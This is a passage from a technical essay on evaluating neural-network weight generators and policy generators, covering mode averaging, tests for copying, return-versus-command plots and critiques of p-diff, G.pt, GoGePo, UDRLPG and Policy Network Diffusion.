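The score should always appear with its three components. Noisy copies and the transformer's outputs both score 0.54, but the copies are too similar to the training networks and the transformer's outputs are too inaccurate. The score also doesn't compare the generated networks with one another, so a generator that kept producing one good new network could score well. Piven and colleagues checked for this separately in 100 generated digit classifiers. The weight similarity between each classifier and its closest match among the others averaged 0.529, so they were not near-copies of each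 other.

The score is also unsuitable for a store like p-diff's, whose checkpoints are nearly copies of one another. A generator that copied them would match their typical similarity and score close to 1.

A low score can be appropriate when a generator has to produce networks that fall between two stored groups. The equivariant generator's networks halfway between the Californian and Puerto Rican income classifiers scored only 0.70 against one group and 0.82 against the other, but they worked in both places.

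### Plotting returns against commands

A policy generator must also produce policies that achieve the commanded return. The usual check is to give it a range of commanded returns, run each resulting policy for several episodes, and plot the measured return against the command. If the generator is perfect, the points lie on the diagonal.

Mode averaging could distort this plot in several ways. If the generator averages many differently arranged policies at every command, its outputs will all be similarly poor and the curve will be nearly flat. If the stored policies differ in arrangement or behaviour only at some returns, the curve should leave the diagonal there and rejoin it where the policies are close variations of one another. Averaging can also raise the curve above the diagonal, as it would for the controllers with gains of 0.4 and 2, whose mean does better than either.

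Other problems can look similar. Lucky episodes in the store can pull the curve below the diagonal at high commands, and some tasks have few policies with intermediate returns. Chance also affects the curve, since the average of 10 episodes has a standard error of about 13 steps if returns have a standard deviation of 40. Each training run should have its own curve so that errors in different runs can't cancel.

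The plot does not reveal copying, because a program that looked up the stored policy with the closest return would also follow the diagonal almost perfectly. One test for copying is to remove all policies with returns between 100 and 150 from a fixed store, train a new generator on the rest and command a return of 125. A lookup program would give a policy with a return near 100 or 150, while a generator that has learned how weights change with return may get closer to 125.

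### Running the mean policy

The most direct test for mode averaging starts with the gap J(θ̄) − c, which shows how far the mean of the stored policies misses a command. Two further steps show whether the generator outputs that mean:

1. Generate G(c) without exploration noise, and measure its return over as many episodes as the mean policy's.
2. Compare the distance from G(c) to θ̄ with the distance from G(c) to the nearest stored policy, after matching hidden units in the second case.

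| Return of the mean | Generator's output | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Far from c | Close to the mean, with a similar return | Harmful mode averaging |
| Close to c | Close to the mean | Harmless averaging, as with p-diff |
| Far from c | Close to one stored policy, with return c | Copying |
| Far from c | Close to neither, with return c | A new policy |

For a generator G trained by squared error, subtracting the variance of the stored policies from the loss at c gives the squared distance from G(c) to their mean, θ̄.

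A single match can be a coincidence, so the test is best repeated at several commands. For example, if the mean policies miss three commands by −80, +30 and −10, and the generator misses them by −75, +25 and −12, averaging is very probably the cause of the generator's errors.

A generated weight vector that is much shorter than the stored ones is an early warning of averaging, and checking its length requires no episodes. The mean of n unrelated vectors of equal length is 1/√n as long as each of them, or 32% for ten. But exploration noise can cause a false alarm because it lengthens the stored vectors. In the policies of Faccio and colleagues, the 65,536 weights between the hidden layers have a combined length of about 9 at the usual initial scale, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a length of about 26. The noisy matrix is therefore about three times as long as the clean one,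 so a generator that works correctly can produce weights that look too short. Also storing each policy's weights without the noise would avoid this.

### What published policy generators report

UDRLPG, GoGePo and G.pt all take a commanded return, and published plots show returns against commands for each. Di Ventura and colleagues averaged UDRLPG's curves over five runs, while Faccio and colleagues showed GoGePo's five runs separately.

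Peebles, Radosavovic and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Learn with Generative Models of Neural Network Checkpoints*, trained G.pt on 10 million Cart-Pole policies from 50,000 training runs. They gave it new, randomly initialised policies and a range of target returns. The returns achieved followed the targets well, but G.pt had little ability to exceed the best return in its training data.

G.pt has the advantage, not shown in the plot, of receiving a starting policy as well as a command. It learns from pairs of checkpoints taken from the same run, and when Peebles and colleagues reorder the hidden units, they apply the same order to both checkpoints. The starting policy therefore indicates which arrangement to use, something a return alone doesn't do.

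There is much less evidence on copying. Faccio and colleagues mapped stored and generated policies in two dimensions, based on their actions in the probing states. The map shows that the generator learned to move from poor policies to good ones, but two dimensions are too few to show whether any output is a copy. Zeng and colleagues did not test G.pt's Cart-Pole policies for copying.

The direct test is missing for UDRLPG, where it matters most. Di Ventura and colleagues don't report the return of any mean policy.

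Liu and Ye's generator in *Policy Network Diffusion* (2026) takes the name of a task as input instead of a return. For each task, they trained one policy, continued training it and saved 200 checkpoints for the generator to learn from. With a separate generator for each task, the generated policies had a higher average return than the original policy on 25 of 30 tasks.

The generated policies' returns also varied surprisingly little. On Hopper, the reported spread fell from 117 for the original policy to 0.6 for the generated ones, and on HalfCheetah it fell from 1,314 to 66. This could be because most outputs were close to the average of the checkpoints, as with p-diff, or because the generator kept returning one good checkpoint.

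Averaging these checkpoints may not work, even though they come from one run. Liu and Ye typically continued training for as long as the original policy had taken to converge, so the checkpoints may have drifted much further apart than p-diff's. On most of these tasks, p-diff did worse than the original policies, with a return of 2,576 on HalfCheetah against 5,079. Liu and Ye's main results include neither the return of the averaged checkpoints nor the distance from each output to its nearest checkpoint. The average takes almost no compute to produce, and its return would show whether the diffusion model improves on it.
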